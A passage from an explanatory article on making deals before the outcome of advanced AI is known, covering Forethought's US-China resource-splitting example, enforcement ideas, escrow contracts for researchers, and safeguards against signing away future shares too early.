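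To test this optimism, Kwa offered to sell shares in his future prizes to anyone who thought the prizes would total at least 1 per cent of the value of the good he did. He suspected that no one would buy, because potential buyers had much better uses for their money now.

### Agreements that cannot wait

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, identifies a drawback of waiting that is missing from the advice to promise very little. Some deals, such as fire insurance, benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out.

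Forethought's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining complete dominance through AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values resources by their logarithm, the gamble is worth

½ × log 10,000 + ½ × log 1 = log 100,

the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources would give each of them about 5,000. Both prefer an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning. Beyond that point the likely winner would rather take the gamble, and an even split is no longer possible.

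The two countries can negotiate, sign and monitor such a deal, so neither has to predict an agent that doesn't exist. Enforcing it is harder. Forethought suggests that the countries could grow at the same pace, so that neither becomes strong enough to gain by cheating. They could also give AI systems the power to retaliate against violations, or jointly build a force to uphold the agreement. Nobody has tested these methods on anything so important, and one side might secretly build the means to break away.

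Private contracts could pay helpers in a similar way. For example, an AI company could promise outside researchers a share of whatever it comes to own. The company can put money it already has into escrow, where a third party holds it until the terms are met. But in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, so courts might not enforce a promise to share stars the company may own in the future.

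Forethought takes seriously the danger of signing too early. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with high inflation and had no experience of financial markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. People who sold their share of the future in a similar way might never earn it back, since AI could make their labour worthless.

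Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, for instance to 10 per cent of their eventual share. The parties could also agree that a future AI model may cancel the deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms when signing. They could then make the deal before it was too late and still have some of the protection Shlegeris wanted to get by thinking the matter over later. They would have to trust the model to distinguish between a deal that was unwise from the start and one that simply turned out badly for the loser.
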